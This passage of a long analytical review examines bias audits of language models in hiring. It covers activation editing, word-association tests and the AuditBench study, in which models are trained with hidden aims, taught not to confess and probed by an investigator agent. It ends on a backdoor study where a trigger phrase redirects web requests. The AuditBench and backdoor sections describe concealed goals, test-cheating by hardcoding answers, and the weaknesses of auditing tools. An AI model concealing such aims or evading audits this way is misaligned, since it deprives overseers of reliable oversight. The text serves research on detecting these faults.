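(2.8, 2.6) + 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.6, 3.2)

The two versions are now identical at this layer, so the later layers can't process them differently. The edit removes the whole difference because the name changed the activation only along u. If the Black-sounding name had produced (3, 2) instead, the edit would have moved that activation to (3.96, 2.72), leaving some difference between the versions that the model could still use.

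A simpler method is to set the position along u to zero instead of the midpoint. In the example, this would turn (6, 5) into (−0.24, 0.32), far from both groups' averages. When Karvonen and Marks tried this, it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

### What the edit achieved and what it cost

With the Meta prompt, the edit reduced the average racial gap to 0.6 points or less in all four models. Across all conditions tested, the average gap was usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. These figures average over the four instructions, and some individual results were worse. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B still accepted women 5.4 points more often than men.

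The edit also removed most of the advantage of the historically Black colleges, although the scenarios used to find the direction were unrelated to them. If prestige or location had caused the advantage, an edit using a direction derived from race should have made little difference. This is good evidence that the models were responding at least partly to race.

The researchers checked for damage with MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Mistral's score fell by 0.1 points, Gemma-2's by 0.5, Gemma-3 27B's by 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7.

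The effect on who got interviews was sometimes much larger. With the Meta prompt, the edit raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53% to 67% and lowered Mistral's from 40% to 33%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma-3 12B's results. With one instruction, its acceptance rate rose from 43% to 72% for White applicants and from 56% to 73% for Black applicants. Removing a preference for Black applicants would not normally raise their acceptance rate, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient. An employer would have to adjust for that.

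Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with a related method on two much smaller models. They trained a program to find the part of the activation that, when copied from one applicant's profile into another's, had the same effect as swapping the names. Averaging that part across applicants cut the bias of Gemma 2B by 37–57%, but changing the prompt's layout could make the edit fail. That part was also large, at 500 of 2,048 dimensions, so it probably contained much besides race. Karvonen and Marks's single direction for race worked across several prompts, but they tested it only on Black and White applicants and gave the models no detailed job descriptions.

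### A test across 177 occupations

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they used public labour-market data to create 100 candidates. They then made eight versions of each candidate, covering every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not, and stated these traits outright in each résumé. In each of 70,800 comparisons, a model chose between two candidates with different qualifications.

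Because the candidates' qualifications differed, the researchers had to estimate how much each trait counted when the rest was equal. They fitted this equation to the choices:

log(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = β₁F + β₂K + β₃D + the effects of qualifications and order

F is 1 if only candidate A is a woman, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise. K and D do the same for Black and disabled candidates. Twenty of the models had been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. For these models, β₁ was 0.119. Since e^0.119 is about 1.13, they chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men. In a hundred choices between such a pair, they would choose the woman about 53 times. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

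All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but the results for disability varied in direction. In field experiments, however, employers give Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than others, according to the reviews that Wang and colleagues use for comparison. Women get 4% more than men. The comparison is rough because those employers judged real applications one at a time.

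### What post-training changed

Ten of the models were also available in versions from before post-training, trained only to predict text. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of post-training as a whole, but not of any particular step in it. Wang and colleagues found that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

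Before post-training, the models' choices were close to random and depended little on anything in the résumés. Post-training made the models respond far more strongly to qualifications as well as to the traits. Dividing each trait's effect by the effect of one extra year of education shows how much the trait counted relative to a qualification.

| Trait | Effect before | Effect after | In years of education, before | In years of education, after |
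|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Relative to the effect of education, the advantages for women and Black candidates hardly changed, and the penalty for disabled candidates nearly halved. Post-training did enlarge the absolute effects, which matters because an applicant's chances depend on them. But this doesn't show that post-training made the models give more weight to race and less to merit. It may mainly have turned a model that chose almost at random into one that used all the information in the résumé.

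To find out why disability fared worse, the researchers examined the post-training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in the study whose training data is fully public. In the safety data, conversations arguing for the equal standing of disabled people were 34% rarer than similar conversations about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. This shortage is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not test this by adding more such conversations and retraining the model.

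They also looked inside Olmo-3 32B. They started with a pair of candidates who were both White, male and not disabled, then changed one label on the first. At each layer they measured how far this moved the activation towards the answer "1" and away from "2":

shift = (h_changed − h_original) · (w₁ − w₂)

h is the activation at the end of the prompt, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights the model uses in its last step to score the two answers. The researchers averaged this quantity over 1,770 pairs and subtracted the average for the same model before post-training.

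The results were near zero in the early layers and spread apart in the deeper ones. By the last layer they were +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability. In that layer, though, the measure is almost the same as the model's preference between the two answers, so it largely repeats the behavioural result. The average for disability across all layers was slightly positive, at +0.049. The researchers changed the label on the résumé, not the activations, so they found where in the network the difference appears but not which layers cause it.

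### Why other studies disagree

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that the direction of racial bias depends on the model's age. They asked 14 models to judge 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in having a Black- or White-sounding name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White candidates.

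The standard test for such data, McNemar's, ignores the pairs in which both candidates got the same answer:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If names made no difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty, so chance can't explain a value of 186. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White candidates. Nine favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias, which fits the matched pairs in Wang and colleagues' study. However, a single model from 2023 is weak evidence about that whole generation.

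A model's age doesn't explain everything, because small models show different biases. In Nguyen and Tan's tests, Gemma 2B admitted White applicants to university about 15 points more often than Black ones, while LLaMA 3.2 3B preferred to hire Asian and Latino applicants. Telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate more than doubled its measured bias in hiring. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested other models and found that instructions to ignore race and gender mostly reduced bias, but made the answers less like those the same model gave when it had no information about either.

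The job advert can also affect candidates' scores. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, keeping the candidates the same and varying the advert. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates. Adverts that asked for a "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who weren't White. In the gender test the job titles changed along with the wording, so the models may have been responding partly to the type of job.

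The same résumé can lead to different conclusions if the auditor asks for a salary instead of an interview decision. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate candidates' pay. The estimates were on average 1–2.8% higher for men than for women with identical work history, education and skills. However, the men's résumés used words such as "decisive", while the women's used words such as "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

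The newest models in these studies show the least bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. They had enough data on hiring to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but not enough on lending or triage.

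The design of their test influenced the results at least as much as race or gender did. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the rankings, roughly twice the largest demographic effect, though the data couldn't establish that the two effects really differed. When the researchers showed a model four identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, it usually said the request was a test of fairness or bias. It also ranked all four equally. But the models did both just as often when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a racial preference. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by mixing names with applications of different quality, which the models seldom described as a fairness test.

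These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different models on different tasks. Those differences make it risky to apply a published result to a particular employer. Someone suing over a screening system, like the plaintiffs in the Workday case, would need paired tests on the model version and exact prompt that the employer used, because changing the company description or asking for stricter selection could create or remove the gap.

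### What removing a direction proves

Paired tests show that changing the name on a résumé changed the model's decision, and editing the model's activations adds evidence about how. If the gap in decisions between names disappears when an auditor neutralises a direction in the activations, then information along that direction was contributing to the gap. Finding the direction would not be enough to show this.

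Such an experiment shows that changing the activations alters the model's behaviour on average, for the prompts tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) warns against concluding from this that the researchers have found the model's only mechanism, or that the edit will work on other prompts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that removing a concept can reveal whether a model uses it but not how.

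The direction may also capture other differences between the two sets of scenarios, such as the class or age a name suggests. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many different directions can have the same effect on a model's behaviour, so a successful edit can't prove that its direction is the model's own representation of race. The college experiment reduces this worry, because the same direction worked on a different signal of race. Neutralising unrelated directions in the same way would help further by showing whether any edit of that size shrinks the gap.

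The edit is a poor way to find out whether race decided a particular applicant's rejection. It made Gemma-3 12B more lenient towards everyone, for example, so if that model rejected a White applicant and then accepted him after the edit, the leniency alone might explain the change. Running the unedited model on his résumé with several Black- and White-sounding names would be simpler and more convincing.

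The edit could be more useful in court as a less discriminatory alternative than as an explanation. Karvonen and Marks showed that the edit removed nearly all of Mistral's racial gap and barely affected its exam score. The employer could reply that exam scores don't measure how well a model picks staff, and the study did not test whether the edited models chose better or worse employees. An employer who uses a commercial model over the internet usually couldn't make the edit, because the supplier controls the activations.

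## Bias held inside a model but absent from its answers

Karvonen and Marks first found a gap in hiring decisions, then looked inside the models for its source. Some researchers go further and claim that an auditor can find bias in a model's activations even when its decisions show no gap. If so, a model could pass every paired test and still be a risk to applicants.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026) make the most direct case that models can hold biases their answers don't show, in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* They examined three small models with public weights (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B) to find out whether models that pass bias tests have lost the associations behind the bias or have only learned not to express them.

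### A score for the user's expertise

The researchers wrote sentences that an expert might say, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others that a novice might say. Subtracting the average activation for the novice sentences from the average for the expert ones gave them a direction, e. To score a new prompt, they took the activation h at its last word or punctuation mark and measured its position along that direction:

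E = h · e / ‖e‖

Here ‖e‖ is the length of e. A higher E means that the activation lies further towards the expert side.

They tested the score on 100 work questions for each of 20 occupations, adding a sentence about who was asking. A prompt might read "How do you reverse a linked list? For reference, I'm a developer." In nearly all occupations, E was higher when the user's job matched the question than when it came from an unrelated field. E was also higher for adults than for children and, in two of the three models, higher for college graduates than for people who had never attended college. The score therefore seems to track something like expertise.

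Fuentes and Mueller also needed a measure of the model's answers. People tend to use simpler language with listeners who know less, so they chose reading level, the average of two standard formulas:

grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

word difficulty = 0.1579 × (percentage of advanced words) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence)

L = ½ (grade level + word difficulty)

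Advanced words are those not on a list of words that American fourth-grade pupils know. An answer with 100 words in 5 sentences, 150 syllables and 20 advanced words has a grade level of 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59 = 9.91, a word difficulty of 3.16 + 0.99 = 4.15, and an L of about 7.0. As a check, the researchers scored articles that teachers of English use in three versions. The elementary versions averaged 8.8, the intermediate ones 10.0 and the advanced ones 10.7.

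Their causal diagram connects the two measures:

question and user's details → expertise score E → answer → reading level L

Details such as the user's occupation, their education, and whether they are an adult or a child should affect E. Race, gender and income should not affect it if occupation and education stay the same. Fuentes and Mueller call a model biased if race, gender or income affects either E or L, so by their definition a model can be biased internally without being biased in its answers.

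### What steering changed

The diagram assumes that E influences what the model writes. To test this, the researchers steered the models by adding a multiple of the direction at a middle layer:

h′ = h + αe

In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, a positive α raised the reading level of the answers and a negative one lowered it, though the size of the effect varied by occupation.

They then used the same direction in a hiring task adapted from Karvonen and Marks, with 111 résumés, again in four versions each. The table shows the share of candidates hired.

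| Model | Steered towards novice | Not steered | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The researchers derived the direction from general sentences about knowing a subject, without using résumés, so its effect on hiring is good evidence that it carries information the models can use in different tasks. But it may not be specific to expertise. In Llama-3-8B, steering along directions for collaboration and adaptability also changed the hiring rate, and most directions for desirable traits at work were similar to one another.

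The steering was also very strong. For Gemma-2-2B, α was 5 or −5, so each shift was five times the average difference between the expert and novice sentences. A shift of that size raised the hiring rate by 25 points. If the effect is proportional and a change of name moves the score by a tenth of the expert–novice difference, the hiring rate would change by only 25 ÷ 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points.

Steering changed Llama-3-8B's decisions dramatically, but without steering, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Strong steering along a direction can therefore alter decisions even if the model's ordinary decisions depend mostly on something else.

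### Differences between groups

In their main test, Fuentes and Mueller changed only the user's stated group, for example from "I'm a man" to "I'm a woman". They report that Gemma-2-2B gave higher expertise scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, and much lower ones to White men. Reading levels hardly varied by race or gender. The researchers conclude that tests of outputs underestimate the bias in these models.

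Income was an exception. The models wrote simpler answers for users who described themselves as low-income, and an ordinary paired test on the answers would have found this. The gap appeared only in the versions trained to follow instructions. That training largely preserved the order of the groups' expertise scores, which fits the idea that training can change what a model expresses without changing its underlying associations.

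The figures give only weak support to the claim about race and gender. Fuentes and Mueller write in the caption to the chart of these results that they observed no significant differences between races or genders. They may have meant only the reading levels, but the chart shows the expertise scores too. They report significant differences within particular occupations, but with 20 occupations and several pairs of groups to compare, a few would appear by chance.

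The hiring results contain a similar contradiction. The main text states that internal signals differ between groups even though hiring rates don't. But the appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in hiring rates or expertise scores. For Gemma-2-2B, the four groups' average scores ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. The study therefore found no bias in the decisions and no clear bias inside the model in the hiring task.

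The results also don't show that hiring was free of bias. If each version of a résumé counts as a separate applicant, a racial gap in Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate would have been statistically significant only at about 9 percentage points or more. The test would have missed a gap of 2 points, which is what Karvonen and Marks found in a larger Gemma-2 model. Directly comparing the versions of each résumé would have been more sensitive.

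Even a significant difference in E would be hard to interpret. When the prompt gives only the user's group, the score comes from the activation at the full stop right after the word for that group. Changing "White" to "Hispanic" is likely to alter that activation slightly, whether or not the model uses the change to judge competence. Comparing harmless descriptions, such as "I'm a cyclist" and "I'm a gardener", would show how much the score normally varies. Reading level is also a narrow measure of behaviour, because a model could give women worse advice at the same reading level.

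### Word association tests

An auditor without access to a model's activations can use a black-box word association test, like the one Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4. Researchers often treat the result as a sign of what is inside the model. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) describe such methods as using a model's outputs to stand in for its internal representations. They distinguish intrinsic bias, which lies in those representations, from extrinsic bias, which appears when a model does a task.

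In one version of the test, the model receives a shuffled list of words about home and work and must write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. As before, the score adds the share of Julia's words that are about home to the share of Ben's that are about work, then subtracts 1. Suppose there are seven words of each kind. The model writes "Julia" after six home words and two work words, and "Ben" after the other six, of which five are about work. The score is

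6/8 + 5/6 − 1 = 0.58

A complete reversal of the stereotype would score −1.

Because the test forces a choice, a model that writes "Julia" after "wedding" may only have detected which stereotype the researcher had in mind. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want every model to score zero, because a model with no such associations might be unable to detect stereotypes. A model that screens abusive posts, for example, needs to associate insults with the groups they target.

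Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, partly avoid this problem by asking questions with a correct answer. The model sees a word such as "salary" and must choose the pair that contains its category. In one round, the choice is between "male + career" and "female + family". In the other, it is between "female + career" and "male + family". The correct answer depends only on whether the word is about careers or families, so sex should make no difference. The measure is

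ΔP = P(correct | stereotyped pairs) − P(correct | reversed pairs)

For careers and families, ΔP was 8.6 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 in GPT-5, the last too small to distinguish from zero. Each result comes from only 160 questions, but together the results suggest that such associations interfere much less in some models than in others. Cohen and Kincaid warn that finding no interference does not prove a model is fair.

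### Reasoning lowers some scores

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai and colleagues' test to four model families, with and without written reasoning before the answer. They ran the test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
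|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the more convincing of the two large drops because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For GPT, they compared two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways. For Llama, they told the model to think step by step.

Reasoning had the largest effect on well-known stereotypes, such as those linking race with guilt or women with family. It made almost no difference when the words described light and dark skin, perhaps because "light" and "dark" also have meanings unrelated to people.

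Apsel and Jones then tested words such as "cause" and "restore". People rate both as neutral, but "cause" tends to appear near unpleasant words and "restore" near pleasant ones. The models without reasoning paired "cause" with unpleasant words and "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning did not significantly change this. So reasoning doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. More likely, some models, while reasoning, apply what they learned in training about avoiding social stereotypes. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that a lower score may mean only that the model got better at this test.

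The same Claude model could look strongly or mildly biased to an auditor depending on whether reasoning is switched on. A test result is therefore relevant only if the employer uses the model with the same reasoning setting as the test.

### Whether associations predict decisions

Those who take hidden associations seriously argue that a stereotype may affect no decisions during an audit but affect some later, after someone changes the instructions or trains the model further. Sceptics reply that an association harms nobody unless it changes what the model does, and that a test of the model's decisions should be able to detect such harm.

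*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that safety training suppressed stereotyped answers on tasks whose format resembled a bias test but left them in place on other tasks. A model can therefore pass a familiar test and still produce stereotypes elsewhere. However, the researchers found this by testing outputs in several formats, so the result supports more varied output tests as much as it supports looking inside the model.

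*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) found that, in word tests, seven models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", the term for people who are not transgender. The researchers then had the models choose which of two invented patients should get a medical appointment. Four of the models chose the transgender patient significantly more often for HIV tests, tests for other sexually transmitted infections and mental health care. Most favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology. Yet when asked directly, all the models said that both patients deserved equal treatment.

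The skew shrank when the researchers gave both patients equally urgent symptoms, but it did not disappear. This is good evidence that a model's decisions can contradict its stated principles, but weaker evidence that the word test predicts those decisions, because a general association between "transgender" and negative words doesn't indicate which appointments a transgender patient will get.

Bai and colleagues tested more directly whether associations predict decisions, by having GPT-4 complete a word association test and then make a related decision. Each increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If those odds were even at a score of 0, the chance of such a decision would rise from 50% to about 73% at a score of 1. But GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so its decision could be influenced by the word list it had just written. It may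 have chosen Ben to lead the management workshop partly because it had already paired "Ben" with "management".

GPT-4 was less biased when it answered yes or no about one person than when it divided two roles between two people. Screening software that assesses applicants one at a time may therefore show less bias than these tests suggest.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a later medical study of ten models, reports detailed results that point in the opposite direction from its abstract, which states that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices. For gender, each increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 0.055, which would reduce an even chance to about 5%. The researchers suggest that obvious stereotypes trigger the models' safety training while subtler ones don't. An effect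 this large in an unexpected direction could also come from a data-coding error.

Their averages also show different levels of bias in associations and decisions. On both scales below, 0 means no bias and 1 means every answer fits the stereotype.

| Topic | Association score | Decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Religion | 0.18 | 0.40 |

An auditor who relied on the word test would have worried most about health insurance. GPT-4o's associations on that topic were as stereotyped as the scale allows, but its decisions leaned slightly against the stereotype.

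*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) looked for a relationship across models instead of topics. The study gave 24 models a word test on altruism and then had them choose between selfish and generous options. The correlation between the two was 0.22, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.57, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. Ten of the models scored above 0.9 on the word test, which left little variation for predicting their choices. The study measured generosity, not the treatment of social groups, so it provides little evidence about discrimination.

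Artificial tests of outputs can fail in the same way. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three short, contrived tests of gender stereotypes about jobs with three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. Across seven models, the one that scored as least biased on a contrived test was also the least biased in realistic use no more often than chance. Results on the realistic tasks also correlated little with one another. These findings count against relying on any general bias score, whether it comes from inside the model or from its outputs, and favour testing the exact use an employer has in mind.

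### Why earlier studies disagreed

Before modern language models existed, researchers were already debating whether a model's internal bias predicts bias in its behavior. Older systems represented each word by a fixed list of numbers, and researchers measured bias by comparing these lists, for example by checking how close "woman" was to "nurse". *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared such scores with errors in applied tasks, including working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech. It found positive correlations only in very restricted settings.

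This was partly because the two measures often covered different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using the same words in both. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed low or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a strong correlation vanished when the researchers measured the two kinds of bias on different sets of text. An internal score may therefore predict behaviour on a closely matched task but be useless on others.

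Newer work on language models is also mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that a model's built-in bias carried over strongly to its behaviour when it received instructions, but *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports evidence that a model's score on an internal measure can change while its behaviour stays the same. Few of these studies concern decisions like a lender's. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that recent research has mostly examined tasks such as summarising text, and much less often automated decisions based on tables of data.

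### The similar dispute about people

Psychologists first thought the human Implicit Association Test revealed hidden attitudes. Apsel and Jones describe a newer view, that it mostly measures which ideas people have often encountered together, regardless of what they believe. The findings of *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* fit this view. If this view is right, a high score may reflect a person's surroundings, or a model's training data, more than how that person or model will treat someone.

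Bai and colleagues agree with psychologists who now ask when the scores predict behaviour, rather than whether they do in general. This question is easier to investigate in a network than in a person, because researchers can alter one association and rerun the same decisions. Karvonen and Marks did something close to this when they neutralised an internal direction for race, and the gap in decisions nearly vanished.

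However, their method works only if the model's answers already show a gap. If a model treats Black and White applicants alike, neutralising the direction can't reduce the difference, so the experiment can't show that the association matters. To support the stronger claim, an internal score would have to predict gaps that appear later. Gemma-3 12B would have been a good test case, because its racial gap was small with Karvonen and Marks's simple prompt and large with the Meta prompt. A useful score, measured with the simple prompt, would have identified that model in advance.

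Fuentes and Mueller suggest that adversarial prompts or further training could make hidden biases appear in a model's answers, but they did not test this. Without such a test, an auditor who finds an unusual association inside a model has reason to run more paired tests, with more varied prompts and more borderline applicants, but cannot yet conclude that the model treats anyone worse.

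## AuditBench, a test of whether auditors can find planted aims

Nobody has a list of the hidden associations in a commercial language model, so researchers can't look up whether a tool has reported one correctly. Searches for harmful aims have the same problem. If an auditor spends a month on a bank's chatbot and finds nothing, the chatbot may be harmless or the auditor may have missed something. *AuditBench* avoids this problem by training 56 models to misbehave in chosen ways and counting how often an auditor identified the planted behaviour.

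### How the test works

The researchers chose 14 behaviours. In one, the model is secretly loyal to Russia and subtly favours its interests when the conversation turns to policy. In another, the model tries to get users emotionally attached to it. Others include inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

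The researchers planted each behaviour in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. Two copies learned it from 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaves this way. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using a weaker method on one of each pair and a stronger method on the other.

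The auditor is an investigator agent, a language model that works through a long task on its own using software tools. Here it was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questions the target, keeps notes, and submits up to ten guesses at the planted behaviour. Another model compares these with the actual behaviour, and the investigator succeeds if any guess matches. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each target with each set of tools, or 896 per set.

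The grader rejects vague answers such as "the model is biased". But an investigator scores the same whether it submits only the correct description or submits nine wrong ones along with it.

### What the tools do

Every investigator could talk to the target, give it general instructions and follow up on its answers. In most of the 13 configurations, the investigator also had one other tool.

In some of these tools, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns them with the target's responses. Depending on the version, the target continues a piece of ordinary text, writes the user's next message, or completes an answer that the tool has started. These tasks differ from the situation in which the target learned not to reveal its planted aim. Auditors can use these tools without access to the weights, though a commercial supplier may not allow all of them.

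The white-box tools include steering, which researchers also used on hiring models. One version tries to make the target answer honestly by adding a direction that separates honest answers from dishonest ones.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each activation h into a small number of recognisable parts:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each a is its strength in this activation. There may be many thousands of directions, but nearly all the strengths are zero. If the two strongest directions are labelled "AI regulation" and "criticism of government", the investigator has a hint about what the target is processing. People or other models write the labels after looking at the texts that activate each direction most strongly, so a label can be wrong.

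A simpler tool, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and scores it against every word in the vocabulary, as the model normally does only after its last layer. This shows which words would score highest if the calculation stopped at that middle layer. Activation oracles are language models that other researchers have trained to describe activations in sentences.

### How often the investigator succeeded

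| Tool added to conversation | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied conversations where the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Varied answers that the tool has started | 51.6% |
| Summaries of standard safety-test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The automatic variety seems to explain the higher success rate. When the investigator could use the same three techniques but had to write the prompts itself, it succeeded 34.5–35.0% of the time, no better than with conversation alone.

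The best tool's 58.0% average success rate depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. On models that learned from documents, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of investigations after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. The four groups of models are the same size, so its average on models that learned from conversations works out at about 31%. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own secret may well produce another such document when it has to continue a text. A company hiding an aim would have no reason to train its model on such documents.

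The white-box tools also helped mainly with the easier models. The table compares the average success rate of the five white-box tools with that of conversation alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| From conversations | +0.9 points | −3.8 points |

On the hardest group, at the bottom right, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

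A sparse autoencoder did make a clear difference in one case. The planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when users discussed specific laws. With conversation alone, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 attempts. The autoencoder showed directions related to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about regulation, and it succeeded in 8 attempts. But with the tool that generates varied texts, it succeeded in 15.

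These results count against the assumption that an auditor with access to the weights will do better than one without. They are weaker evidence against white-box methods in general, because the white-box tools other than steering read the target's activations only on 50 fixed, generic questions. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of Russia may leave no trace in those activations.

### Why useful evidence did not always help

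Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to turn into a correct answer, partly because it often didn't use the tools. In two-thirds of the investigations where the investigator could choose a text for the target to continue, it never did so.

Tools could also distract the investigator. The safety-test summaries came from Petri, a program that puts a model through prepared scenarios, many of them about sabotage. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them, and half of them used their questions to follow up Petri's suggestions. They found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 investigations, while investigators that could only talk to the target found it in 60 of 64. Steering the target towards honesty did more harm. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator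 wasted effort on these false confessions.

An investigator can read the right evidence and still not think of the right explanation. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder's output included directions related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. An auditor looking for race discrimination has an easier task because they already know from the law which traits to test, whereas an auditor looking for any harmful aim has no such list.

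### The missing clean models

All 56 targets had a planted behaviour, and the investigator was told this in its instructions. The researchers used the original Llama model to check that the planted behaviours were stronger than normal, but they do not report running the investigator on a clean model, so *AuditBench* provides no false-alarm rate. The instructions also encourage the investigator to finish with close to ten candidates if the evidence supports them, so it would probably report faults for a clean model too. It is also unclear how often ten generic guesses, including flattery, would contain the right answer by luck.

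A regulator would need an investigator that either accuses a model or clears it. Suppose one existed and correctly accused 58% of models with a hidden aim. If the regulator audited 1,000 models and 50 had such an aim, the investigator would correctly accuse 29. The reliability of an accusation would then depend on how many of the other 950 models the investigator wrongly accused.

| False-alarm rate | Clean models accused | All models accused | Share of accusations that are right |
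|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 48 | 60% |
| 10% | 95 | 124 | 23% |
| 50% | 475 | 504 | 6% |

In general,

share of accusations that are right = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of models with a hidden aim, d is the share of those that the audit catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. For the first row, this is 0.05 × 0.58 divided by (0.05 × 0.58 + 0.95 × 0.02), or 0.60.

In the last row, an accusation barely raises the probability of a hidden aim above the 5% starting rate. Other evidence can make accusations more reliable. If the regulator audits only companies that a whistleblower has reported, and half of those have a hidden aim, then p is 0.5 and 85% of accusations are correct even with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A judge may ask for a method's known error rate, but couldn't do this calculation with the published *AuditBench* results.

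### Audits that included clean models

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, measured both kinds of error on a narrower task. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a secret phrase in the prompt triggers. Bulut trained small models to write code, and some of them would send web requests to a different address whenever the phrase appeared. A script compared each model's weights with the original's and produced a one-page list of the words that the training had affected most. A language model then read the page, along with a short statement of what the training was supposed to change.

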